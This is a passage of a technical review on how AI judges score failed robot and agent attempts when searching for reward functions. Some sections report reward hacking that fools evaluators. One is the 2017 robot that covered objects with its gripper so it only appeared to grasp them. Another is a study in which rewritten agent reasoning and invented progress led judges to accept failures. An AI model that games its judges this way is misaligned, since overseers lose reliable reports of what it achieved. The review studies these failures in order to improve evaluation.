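A list of subtasks like RDA's would avoid this mistake. With "pick up the key", "unlock the door" and "reach the goal" on the list, the agent holding the key gets one mark out of three and the agent at the door gets none. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for robot arms that have to back away from an object to get a better grip. A score based on visual distance to the goal can fall when the arm backs away, while a score based on a written procedure can rise if the procedure includes that step. If the procedure is wrong, though, the score rises smoothly for the wrong behaviour.

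### Where the preference for nearness comes from

Nearness, alignment, contact and a final frame that resembles the goal are good signs in a successful demonstration because they usually come just before success. Liang and colleagues point out that the large robot video datasets researchers use to train judges consist mostly of such demonstrations. In those videos, a gripper that reaches a handle nearly always goes on to pull it.

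The training labels can also build in the preference. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a VLM to watch a robot and estimate its progress at each moment. For videos from simulation, they calculated the correct answer from two distances:

y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to its goal)

The weight β is between 0 and 1 and depends on the task. A smaller y means more progress.

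Measured by how far y falls towards zero, an arm that never touches the cube can score better than one that briefly lifts it. Suppose the arm starts 40 centimetres from the cube, the cube is 20 centimetres below the mark, and β is 0.5, so y starts at 30. An arm that hovers 2 centimetres from the cube lowers y to 11, which is 63% of the way to zero. An arm that lifts the cube briefly, drops it and ends up 10 centimetres away lowers y only to 15, or 50% of the way.

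Real videos come without measurements, so the team labeled their progress by time. A frame halfway through a demonstration is labeled 50%, and the labels decrease when a segment is played backwards. Labels based on measurements or time suit tasks in which the hand goes straight to the object and the object goes straight to its goal, but not tasks that require a detour.

Showing the model actual failures during training seems to reduce the problem. Schroeder and colleagues made failed attempts in simulation by inserting random actions into demonstrations. A version trained without these attempts more often gave high scores to states that only looked close to success, such as a gripper that was near a handle but never pulled it.

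### Scoring one attempt at a time

Most tests of visual judges ask for a score or a verdict on a single attempt. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind. (They are a different group from Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, who built RDA.) In the test, 22 models scored 2,831 videos of real robots, each with a written task, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (complete success). Each video also had a reference score that a person had checked. The table shows, for some of the models, the average gap between the model's score and the reference, where lower is better. The RoboArena part of the test consists of real trials of robot policies, with natural successes and failures.

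| Model | Average error overall | Average error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The team trained RoboReward 8B for this purpose. The other models date from 2025, and newer ones do better on some of the tests below.

All five models did worse on RoboArena than overall, and the way the team made the failures outside RoboArena may explain some of the difference. Those failures are successful demonstrations with a new instruction or with the end cut off. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot, but the new instruction is to put it on a shelf. In videos like this, the robot moves competently towards a different goal, which is not how a badly trained policy usually fails.

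Another result suggests that a model can get much better at recognising artificial failures without getting better at judging real ones. Adding the artificial failures to the training of the team's smaller model cut its overall error from 1.45 to 0.85, but its error on RoboArena, where the failures are real, stayed at about 0.80.

A judge can have an average error below one point and still be useless for ranking failed attempts. Suppose three attempts deserve scores of 1, 2 and 3. A judge that gives them 2, 3 and 4 has an average error of 1 but puts them in the right order. A judge that gives all three a 2 can't rank them, even though its average error is only 0.67.

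Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues also looked closely at three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data:

- A robot told to open a drawer missed the handle, and the drawer stayed closed. The model gave it 5 out of 5.
- Another attempt at the same task opened the drawer. The model gave it 2.
- A robot told to put a toy monkey on a towel was still holding the toy above the towel at the end. The model gave it 5.

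All three scores are wrong, but they would affect a choice between failures differently. In the drawer task, an attempt that achieved nothing scored higher than one that succeeded, and a judge that makes this kind of mistake can't be trusted to rank failures either. The robot holding the toy right above the towel only had to lower it and let go, so that attempt may well deserve first place among the failures. The best failure is often the easiest to mistake for a success, so a judge can wrongly call an attempt a success and still be right that it was the most promising.

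For the same reason, a stricter pass mark doesn't help with ranking. If a judge gives each attempt a number and counts anything above 0.5 as a success, raising the cutoff to 0.9 reduces the number of false successes. But the attempts stay in the same order, so the same one still wins an all-zero round.

The team then asked the model to describe the three videos. For the closed drawer, it reported that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box. For the open drawer, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that in the first case the visual evidence was incomplete and the model filled in what usually happens in such a task. Such errors matter for diagnosing a reward function as well as for choosing one. A language model that read the first description would conclude that the robot can already grasp the handle,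 and would look for the fault in the wrong part of the reward.

### Successes that did not happen

Schroeder and colleagues used several models as the only source of reward for robots learning 40 tasks, and compared each model's estimate of success with the true result. Robots that failed with GPT-5 or a Gemini model as judge usually still received high estimates of success, whereas those that failed with SOLE-R1, the team's own model, usually received low ones.

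This is a harsher test than choosing between finished policies, because a policy that trains on a judge's scores will find the judge's mistakes and exploit them. Still, the mistakes themselves are informative. The team reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the errors by their main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
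| Couldn't tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Gave credit for looking close | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that didn't happen | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general models' most common error was to report a success that the video contradicted. For example, they judged that a hand near an object was holding it, or that an object hidden from the camera had been lifted. They also gave attempts credit for looking close to success. Both kinds of error favour the arm that hovers beside the cube, and together they make up more than half of each general model's errors.

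Giving failed attempts credit for looking close to success does more damage when ranking them than when judging only whether each one succeeded. When SOLE-R1 makes this mistake, it usually gives a moderate score. If it gives the hovering arm 60% and the swiping arm 40%, both scores still correctly mark the attempts as failures, so this does no harm if the aim is only to detect successes. But in a round without successes, the hovering arm ranks first because it looked closer.

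A judge can also underrate the better candidate by missing a brief event. A latch may open or a switch may flip in a fraction of a second with hardly any change in the picture, so a model that sees only occasional frames may miss it. Picking up the key is one such event. The agent that picks it up still looks far from the goal, and the judge can easily overlook the one action that sets it apart from other distant agents. In simulation, a program can record these events directly, and the judge should receive that record along with the video.

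### The right movement in the wrong place

A robot can also carry out every movement well and still fail. Liang and colleagues tested this with newer models and failures that arose naturally. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each condition of a task became true and when it stopped being true. They then tested 27 judges, including seven general VLMs.

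In one video, a robot has to put a product in a basket but releases it into the wrong one. The correct progress score drops back to zero at that point. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, two of the general models, kept raising their scores, and Claude Opus 5.5 ended at full progress. In another video, a robot makes the movements of watering a plant without watering it, and the watering can later tips over. Claude Opus 5.5 and five of the other judges shown kept their scores level or raised them after the failed watering, while GPT-6 Luna and two others lowered theirs.

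The general models' prompt for scoring a whole video included a warning that movement and elapsed time alone don't show that a task is complete, but a sentence in the prompt evidently isn't enough to prevent this mistake.

Models detect other failures more easily. The general models that saw whole videos lowered their scores in 12% to 39% of cases after a robot dropped an object or failed to release it properly, but in at most 6% after it put an object in the wrong place. An object in the wrong basket looks like a success unless the judge checks the basket against the instruction.

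These percentages measure whether a score falls at the right moment, which matters most when a policy learns from the score at every step. To choose between finished attempts, a judge needs only a good final score, and the best models are much better at that. Liang and colleagues took 34 failures in which the robot made the right movements without the required effect, or broke a condition such as the destination. They counted how many reached the median final score of the completed attempts at the same task:

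| Judge | Failures that scored like a success |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% |
| Robometer | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% |
| VLAC-8B | 72% |

Robometer, VLAC-Cut and VLAC-8B are models trained to judge robots. With 34 failures, the difference between 6% and 12% is only two attempts, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Of the judges shown, only VLAC-Cut ended near zero on the wrong-basket video, so a single example is weak evidence of how a judge will do overall.

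An attempt that puts the product in the wrong basket should score zero in a test of whether the instruction was followed, but that score may not be right for choosing a candidate reward function. The policy can already find the product, grasp it, carry it and let go. If its reward contains the wrong target position, correcting one line of code might be enough. A policy that heads for the right basket but can't keep hold of the product may need much more work. A judge that gave the wrong-basket attempt a high score could therefore be making a good forecast for the wrong reason. The judge would still need to recognise what went wrong, because otherwise nobody would know to correct the target.

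Elapsed time can also mislead a judge. On 131 attempts that had setbacks or ended incomplete, Liang and colleagues compared each judge's score with the true state of the task and with the time elapsed. For 17 of the 27 judges, the score tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task on most of these attempts. If every rollout runs to the same time limit, elapsed time adds about the same amount to each score and may not change the ranking. But if knocking the cube off the table ends an episode early, an arm that hovers until the time limit would have an advantage unrelated to the task.

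### What the camera shows

All of these judgments also depend on where the camera is. In one video from Liang and colleagues, a robot successfully opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. A camera in front of the robot shows every step, but the camera on its wrist doesn't show the opener going in. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest general models, gave a final progress score of 1.00 from the front view and 0.04 from the wrist view. PRIMO-R1, a specialised judge, went from 1.00 to 0.33.

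Of the 1,117 videos, 374 showed only part of what a judge would need and 28 showed too little to judge the task. The team compared 26 judges' accuracy on good and poor views of the same attempts, and 24 were less accurate on the poor views.

None of the judges could report that they couldn't see enough. The team tested 22 views that showed nothing of the task. When general models had to choose whether the second of two frames was closer to success than the first, six of the seven chose "closer" in 55% to 99% of cases. When shown the whole video, they gave nearly constant scores. That is more sensible, but a candidate would get no credit for progress made out of view.

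Filming every candidate with the same camera is necessary but not enough to make the comparison fair. One policy may reach for the cube from the left and another from the right, so only one blocks the view with its own arm. Depending on the judge, the hidden attempt could lose credit for a real grasp or gain credit for a lift that never happened.

More cameras help some judges. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared frames from three cameras at once, its score on a measure that gives equal weight to progress and setbacks rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Combining the views this way also worked better than taking a majority vote of the model's separate verdicts on each view. But with whole videos, the vote worked better than the combined input for all four general models in that comparison. Extra views are easy to add in simulation, because a saved rollout can be replayed and filmed from any angle.

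### Ranking failures against each other

Telling success from failure and ranking failures are different skills, and most of the results so far measure the first. The closest that Liang and colleagues come to the second is a test on 28 tasks for which they had several attempts with different degrees of completion. They checked how often the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. They also calculated Kendall's τ for each judge, which measures how well two rankings agree:

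τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A judge that guesses averages 0, and a judge that orders every pair correctly gets 1.

| Judge | Picked the most complete attempt | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 0.63 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 75% | 0.57 |
| Jev 1.14 | 75% | 0.50 |
| TOPReward | 38% | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 44% | 0 |

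These results are encouraging, but they include groups that contain successful attempts. Nearly half of all attempts in the benchmark were complete successes, and a judge can do well on groups that mix successes and failures without being able to rank the failures.

Suppose a task has two successful attempts and two failed ones, and one failure got further than the other. A judge recognises the successes but can only guess which failure is better. It always picks a successful attempt, so it gets 100% on the first measure. Of the six pairs it has to order, the four that match a success with a failure are all correct, the pair of successes is a tie and counts as zero, and the pair of failures averages out to zero. That gives τ = 4/6, or about 0.67, which is close to the best result in the table. A perfect judge would get 5/6, or about 0.83, because of the tie.

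These figures don't show how well GPT-6.1 Sol would judge attempts in an all-zero round. They also don't show that it was guessing about the failures, because the real groups varied in size and make-up. A score based only on pairs of failed attempts would be more useful, and the team could calculate one from its labels of partial completion.

The team also took 33 attempts, from 11 tasks, that had made no lasting progress and counted how many scored as high as a typical success. The share was 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Robometer and 58% for TOPReward. An attempt scored that high would probably rank above a failure that had completed half of the task, as long as the judge scored the half-finished one sensibly.

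The benchmark also scores attempts separately or compares two moments of the same video. Unlike the Gran Turismo system, it doesn't ask a judge to compare two different attempts side by side. Seeing both attempts might help a judge notice that one hand is holding the cube and the other is only near it, or it might only draw attention to which hand is nearer.

Asking what still has to happen before the task is complete seems better than asking how close each attempt came. In the corridor, a judge answering that question would immediately favour the agent with the key. Judges that work this way aren't reliable yet, though. ProcVLM writes out the remaining steps before scoring, and SOLE-R1 also reasons about the next step, but both reported a setback in about a third of the moments when the robot was making progress.

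## Preference for plausible explanations and natural movement

To rank the two agents in the corridor correctly, a judge has to know that the door is locked. A failed rollout doesn't show how the task should end, so the judge has to fill in the ending from experience. This favors attempts that fit the judge's expectations. A person may favor smooth movement because they expect it from a competent robot, and a language model that reads the reward code may favor code that has the usual components and explains each one clearly.

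### Two models of human preference

Researchers who train agents on people's choices between clips need a formula that connects the choices to what people value. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. "Reward" here means what the viewer cares about, which may differ from the candidate reward that trained the policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this amount the partial return. They propose that people instead judge how far the agent's choices fell short of the best available ones, which they call regret. When every action has a predictable result, the two quantities are

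partial return = Σ r_t

regret = V*(start) − (Σ r_t + V*(end))

Σ r_t is the total reward over the steps of the clip, and V*(s) is the reward an agent could still collect from position s if it made the best possible choices. Regret is zero if every choice in the clip was the best one available, and positive otherwise. If d is the difference between two clips in partial return or in regret, the probability that a person picks the better clip on that measure is

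P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The two models make different predictions about the corridor. Suppose a viewer values reaching the goal at 50, subtracts 1 for each action and doesn't mind waiting. Both clips last four time steps. The agent needs 14 actions to reach the goal from the start, so V*(start) is 50 − 14 = 36.

| | Waiting at the door | Holding the key |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | 2 | 4 |
| Partial return | −2 | −4 |
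| Value of the final position | 50 − 16 = 34 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Regret | 36 − (−2 + 34) = 4 | 36 − (−4 + 40) = 0 |

A viewer who judges by partial return picks the agent at the door 88% of the time, because that agent has used less effort, while one who judges by regret picks the agent with the key 98% of the time.

The regret calculation treats each clip as if the agent could carry on afterwards. If the attempt actually ends when time runs out, both final positions have zero value, and regret ranks the clips in the same order as partial return. Knox and colleagues note that the two models always agree when both clips have the same start and finish in a final state. So two sensible viewers can disagree about failed attempts just because one imagines the attempt continuing, which is another reason to tell judges what will happen to the winner.

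To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught online volunteers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, including how much each event was worth, and asked them to compare clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The partial-return model gave the choices people made an average probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published losses of 0.62, 0.57 and 0.69.) The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

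The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best choices, which is doubtful for a task that no policy has yet completed. A viewer who wrongly believes that the door is unlocked would think the goal is 6 actions from the start, 4 from the door and 9 from the key. The regret of the agent at the door then falls to 44 − (−2 + 46) = 0, and the regret of the agent with the key rises to 44 − (−4 + 41) = 7. This one false belief reverses the ranking, even though the viewer reasons in the same way as before.

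Training can change which preference model people follow. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught ten people to compare clips by partial return and another ten to compare them by regret. Each group's choices then fitted the model it had learned significantly better than an untrained group's choices did. When people learned a model in one game and judged clips from another, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret didn't. The team suspects that working out regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had less consistent effects.

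It is therefore worth asking judges "Which would you keep training?", but that may not be enough. Regret is closer to what the search needs but harder to apply, so for an all-zero round, judges need practice on the task itself, or at least a list of the steps it requires.

### What viewers fill in

In a well-known early case, people gave a simulated robot credit for grasping objects it hadn't grasped. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the experiment, which used a method published the same year by Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person repeatedly chose the better of two short clips, a program learned a reward from the choices, and an agent trained on that reward. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team added thick white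 lines to the picture to help people judge depth, which fixed this particular problem.

The viewers saw a gripper covering an object and assumed it had grasped the object, because that is usually the case when a gripper looks that way. The robot was trained on their choices, so each mistaken choice reinforced covering the object without grasping it. Policies in a reward search don't train on the judge's verdicts, but they can still end up in a misleading position by chance, and an arm rewarded for hovering near the cube will often be in one.

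Expectations about movement can also lead viewers to choose the wrong reward. Many shaped rewards include a penalty for effort or sudden motion. If the penalty is too large, the policy learns to do very little, which looks calm and steady. A viewer who takes smooth movement as a sign of skill will then choose the reward that most discourages the policy from attempting the task. Odd movement, like the spinning in the Humanoid trial, is good evidence that something has gone badly wrong, but smooth movement is much weaker evidence that a policy is about to succeed.

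### Reward functions that sound sensible

If the judge also reads the reward code, expectations about rewards affect the judgment, and even experts' expectations can be poor. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world in hour-long sessions. The participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings.

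The agent in this world should spend as many of its 200 time steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again, and the water is in a different corner from the food. A reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues call a reward function valid if the best policy under it does as well on the real task as the best policy under the task's own measure.

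When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards were valid. Only 14 were also valid when the food and water were as far apart as possible, so 53% of the participants had written a reward that failed to describe the task. 97% of participants shaped their rewards, although all the available algorithms could learn from the task's own measure without shaping.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers in that order, and they trace many of these mistakes to this habit. One participant gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the best situation, and −1 to being both, the worst. The participant explained that avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger, and gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry.

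The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the reward sounds reasonable. An agent that keeps drinking gets 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away, a successful trip consists of about nine steps there at 0.3, ten steps of eating at 1, and nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, at −1. The total is 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or roughly 0.13 per step. Many trips would earn less, because the agent may become thirsty before it reaches the food.

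Each of the four numbers is defensible on its own, and the fault appears only when the rewards add up over time. Only 30% of the participants mentioned this kind of accumulation. A judge who checks whether each component of a candidate reward makes sense, as the participants did, would probably approve this one, and the explanation that came with it would make approval more likely.

Experts seem to know which quantities matter. When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from a reward written by a person, it outperformed both Eureka alone and the person's reward alone on every task they tried, even where the person's reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at identifying which variables matter but less good at combining them. If so, a person's remark that a reward ignores the cube's height deserves more trust than their opinion on how much to weight it.

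Whether a reward works also depends on the learning algorithm, which a judge can't identify from the code or a video. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learning algorithm on 5,196 rewards in the same kind of world and ranked the rewards by results. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 and repeated the ranking, the two rankings were almost unrelated (Kendall's τ = 0.07). Most of these rewards came from trying every combination of a few preset numbers, but 107 rewards written by the participants were ranked hardly more consistently. Comparing their rankings under four algorithms, two at a time, gave τ from −0.08 to 0.25. A judge who favours rewards like those that worked in the past may therefore be relying on experience that doesn't apply to the current algorithm.

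The participants' own choices had the same problem. Of 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count these 15 as having overfitted, meaning they tuned the reward too closely to one setup. This criterion is loose, since an earlier reward had to do better with only one of the three algorithms, and someone who intends to use a single algorithm may reasonably tune for it. All of these results come from a single, very simple world.

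### Language models that read explanations

A language model acting as judge often reads explanations along with the candidate reward, because language models write them readily. The reward usually has descriptive component names and comments, and sometimes a paragraph about why it should work. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) measured how such text affects a judge, in a text-only experiment without agents. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Several judges then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning that led to it.

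| Judge | Marked correct: answer only | Marked correct: with reasoning | Right verdicts: answer only | Right verdicts: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 93.2% | 38.6% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% | 63.4% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |

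Reading the reasoning made the small judges accept nearly everything, while two of the three large ones became stricter and more accurate. The published figures imply that the stricter judging also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reject more correct answers, from about 9% when it saw only the answers to about 44% when it also saw the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

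Tu and colleagues also altered the reasoning to see what influenced the judges. When they inserted true but irrelevant facts, which made the text less fluent, nearly all the judges rejected more answers. Inserting false facts instead increased the effect. So the judges respond to accuracy, but they also penalize awkward writing even when everything in it is true.

This leniency looks much less harmful when most of the answers are correct. On a set of school mathematics problems where 94% of the answers were right, reading the reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it had started accepting 99% of the answers. A judge tested mostly on successful attempts could score very well for the same reason, and then be useless in a round where every attempt has failed.

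Leniency that raises every candidate's score equally wouldn't change the ranking, but explanations vary in quality. If two reward functions produce equally poor policies, a judge that reads both functions may choose the one with clearer comments.

Experiments on agents also show that plausible explanations can mislead judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) used 800 recorded attempts at tasks on websites. It reports that rewriting the agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions or observations, raised the rate at which vision-language judges accepted failures by up to 90%. Inventing signs of progress was more effective than changing the style. Most robot policies don't write down their reasoning, so in a reward search the risk comes from text about the policy, such as a comment in the code that a component "ensures a firm grip".

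*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found that models judging web browsing, computer use and robotics tend to approve of what the agent did, which it calls agreement bias. The bias appeared in more than 13 model families, and giving the models more computation for each verdict didn't remove it. It helped to ask the model to describe good behaviour first, from only part of the information about the attempt, and then to judge the attempt against that description. This makes it harder for the model to adjust its standard to fit the attempt. But the standard still comes from the model's own expectations, so if those include the wrong route to the goal, the second step applies that mistake more consistently.

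### Order, length and resemblance

The order in which attempts are presented can also affect the verdict. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had GPT-4 Turbo compare 1,800 pairs of routes through mazes, each described in text. The model chose the second route 56% of the time and the first 43%. They asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. If the percentages cover both orders, the model chose whichever route came second both times for at least 13% of pairs. Newer models may do better, but asking in both orders takes only one extra question per pair. It is most useful when the attempts are hard to tell apart, as failures often are, because a small preference for one position can decide the verdict.

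Length may also influence judges. *BabelJudge* (2026), which tests language models as judges of text records of agents using software tools, names a trajectory-length bias, a preference for the longer record even if the extra steps add nothing. It also lists failures to notice calls to nonexistent tools and wrong values passed to real ones. The test starts from a correct record and damages it in one of nine ways, so the right verdict is known in advance. Length bias is a particular risk when every attempt has failed, because an agent that keeps trying useless actions produces a longer record than one that makes real progress and then gets stuck.

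The evidence is thinnest on whether models favour output that resembles their own. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B judged its own answers less leniently than Llama 3.1 8B did. This doesn't suggest favouritism, but it doesn't rule it out, because the two judges differ in many other ways. A proper test would have several models write candidate rewards, train a policy on each, and have every model judge all the policies. It would then compare whether each model ranks the policies trained on its own rewards higher than the other judges do.

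### When the designer is also the judge

A reward search could have a related problem even if no model favours its own work as such. If the same family of models writes the rewards and judges the results, a bias from its training affects both steps. For example, a bias toward a conventional way of opening a drawer would make the models more likely to write rewards for that movement and to rate failed attempts that resemble it as promising.

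Suppose 14 of 16 candidates take the conventional approach, two take an unusual one, and each candidate is equally likely to be the best starting point. A fair judge would pick an unusual candidate 2/16 = 12.5% of the time. A judge half as likely to choose any given unusual candidate as any given conventional one would pick an unusual candidate only 1/15 of the time, or about 7%. The winner then serves as the model for the next round, which will probably contain even fewer unusual candidates.

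This problem could affect RDA at several points, because GPT-5 divides the task into subtasks, writes the rewards and scores the rollouts. A policy that reaches the goal a different way could lose points for every subtask it skips. Using another company's model as the judge might help, but only if that model has different biases, and models trained on similar text and video may share many of them.

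Such a search could miss good rewards that differ from what an expert would write, as results from Eureka show. Ma and colleagues calculated how strongly each Eureka reward for the nine Isaac tasks correlated with the reward a human expert had written for the same task. Most correlated weakly, and most of those did better than the expert's. The correlation tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few rewards were negatively correlated with the expert's, meaning they tended to be high where the expert's was low, and still performed much better. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards for difficult tasks are further from the best possible ones, so a different reward has more room to improve on them.

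A judge who rejected every reward that an expert found strange would have thrown away some of Eureka's best. This doesn't show that strange rewards are better on average. Eureka could use F to pick out the few unusual rewards that worked, but when every candidate scores zero, nothing distinguishes those from unusual rewards that are simply wrong. GPT-4 wrote these rewards, so a language model might not have found them strange. The result suggests that people and models have different ideas of what a normal reward looks like, which is an argument for having a person judge what a model has written.

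An unusual reward can also produce ordinary movement. A judge who sees only the rollouts and physical measurements can't penalize a candidate for strange code or favor it for a well-written comment. But the judge often needs the code to diagnose a failure. A reasonable compromise is to have the judge rank the attempts without the code, then read it and explain any change to the ranking. Removing the comments and giving the components neutral names would remove most of the persuasive text without changing the calculations.

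### Instructions about manner

When the instruction is to jump like a human or push a box smoothly, how the robot moves is part of the task, so a viewer's expectations about natural movement are direct evidence rather than a distraction. In OpenAI's 2017 work, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. The robot trained on that reward completed a much less elegant backflip, and the programmers found it hard to write down what the viewer had conveyed by choosing.

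People leave some requirements of this kind unstated. A designer who asks for a policy that lifts a cube may not mention violent movement, but would want to know about it if they planned to use a real arm. The students who preferred Eureka's slower, more stable runner may have been applying a similar requirement.

Manner and progress can favor different candidates, and a judge asked only which attempt is better has to decide how much each one counts. It is safer to ask the judge first what each policy still has to do to complete the task, and then how well its movement fits the instruction. For charging plugs and locked doors, the first answer should decide the choice and the second should at most break ties. For the human-like jump, manner can reasonably outweigh height.

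## How selecting the top score magnifies a judge's errors

A judge that likes smooth movement or well-explained code gives some candidates more credit than they deserve. Those candidates are the most likely to come first, so the score of a round's winner is usually too high. With more candidates, the judge is more likely to badly overrate at least one.

### What one round of judging gains

Each candidate has a true promise, such as the probability V that revising it leads to a success, and the judge gives it a score. Suppose promise and score each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across the candidates. Their correlation r is 1 if the score tracks promise perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if the judge tends to prefer worse candidates. The standard deviation σ measures how much the candidates differ in promise. The expected gain over a random pick then follows in three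 steps.

1. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the average has, on average, a promise that is r × σ × z above the average.
2. The highest of K scores is on average m_K standard deviations above the average, where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.
3. Putting m_K in place of z gives

gain = r × σ × m_K

| Candidates K | m_K | Gain if r = 0.69 | Gain if r = 0.40 |
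|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39σ | 0.23σ |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.80σ | 0.47σ |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.22σ | 0.71σ |

A perfect judge would gain σ × m_K, so r is also the share of that gain a judge achieves. Using 16 candidates instead of 5 requires more than three times as much training but raises the gain by only half.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive an equivalent result for language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. It is a form of the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a trait will change if only the best animals breed. By the same calculation, if a score is the true promise plus an unrelated error, only a fraction r² of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. That is about half at r = 0.69 and about a sixth at r = 0.40. When Hu and Tang chose the best of four rewrites using 16 test questions, between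 1% and 51% of the winner's lead remained on other questions, depending on the model and task.

### From an agreement rate to a correlation

The Gran Turismo study measured how often the judge agreed with people, not a correlation. Under the same assumptions, though, the probability that a judge puts two random candidates in the right order is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

When the judge has both video and trajectory data, the 74% agreement corresponds to r ≈ 0.69. When it has only video, the 63% agreement corresponds to r ≈ 0.40. Choosing from 5 candidates with the trajectory data therefore gains slightly more than choosing from 16 without it, according to the table above.

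These correlations are rough, mainly because they treat people's labels as the truth. The people in that study agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.78. If their errors were independent, each person's correlation with the truth would be √0.78 ≈ 0.88. The judge's correlation with people was 0.69, so its correlation with the truth would be 0.69 / 0.88 ≈ 0.78. But if the same superficial features impress both people and the judge, the judge's true correlation is lower than its agreement with people suggests. Both were also judging how well the cars drove, which may not be a good way to tell which reward function is worth revising.

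The formula also assumes that a judge gives each candidate one score. The Gran Turismo system instead ranks candidates using the verdicts from all their pairwise comparisons, and independent mistakes in those verdicts would partly cancel out. Promise also may not follow a bell curve, since most failed candidates may have almost none and one or two may have a lot.

Another assumption is that the judge is equally accurate about every candidate. Suppose 16 candidates are equally promising, but an arm blocks the camera in one video, making the error in that candidate's score three times as large as the others. That candidate will come first about 28% of the time, compared with 6% if all the errors were the same size. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) proves that picking the top score can earn only a small multiple of an average draw when some options have much noisier scores than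 others.

### Why failed attempts are the hard case

In an all-zero round, the candidates may all have little promise and differ little from each other. This reduces the gain twice, because a smaller σ also lowers r. If the judge's errors have standard deviation e,

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

With e = 1 and K = 16, σ = 1 gives an r of 0.71 and a gain of about 1.25, while σ = 0.2 gives an r of 0.20 and a gain of about 0.07. When the candidates differ a fifth as much, choosing between them gains only about an eighteenth as much. The judge's rate of correct pairwise verdicts also falls from 75% to 56%, even though e is unchanged. An agreement rate measured on cars that can drive is therefore a poor guide to the judge's accuracy on cars that can't.

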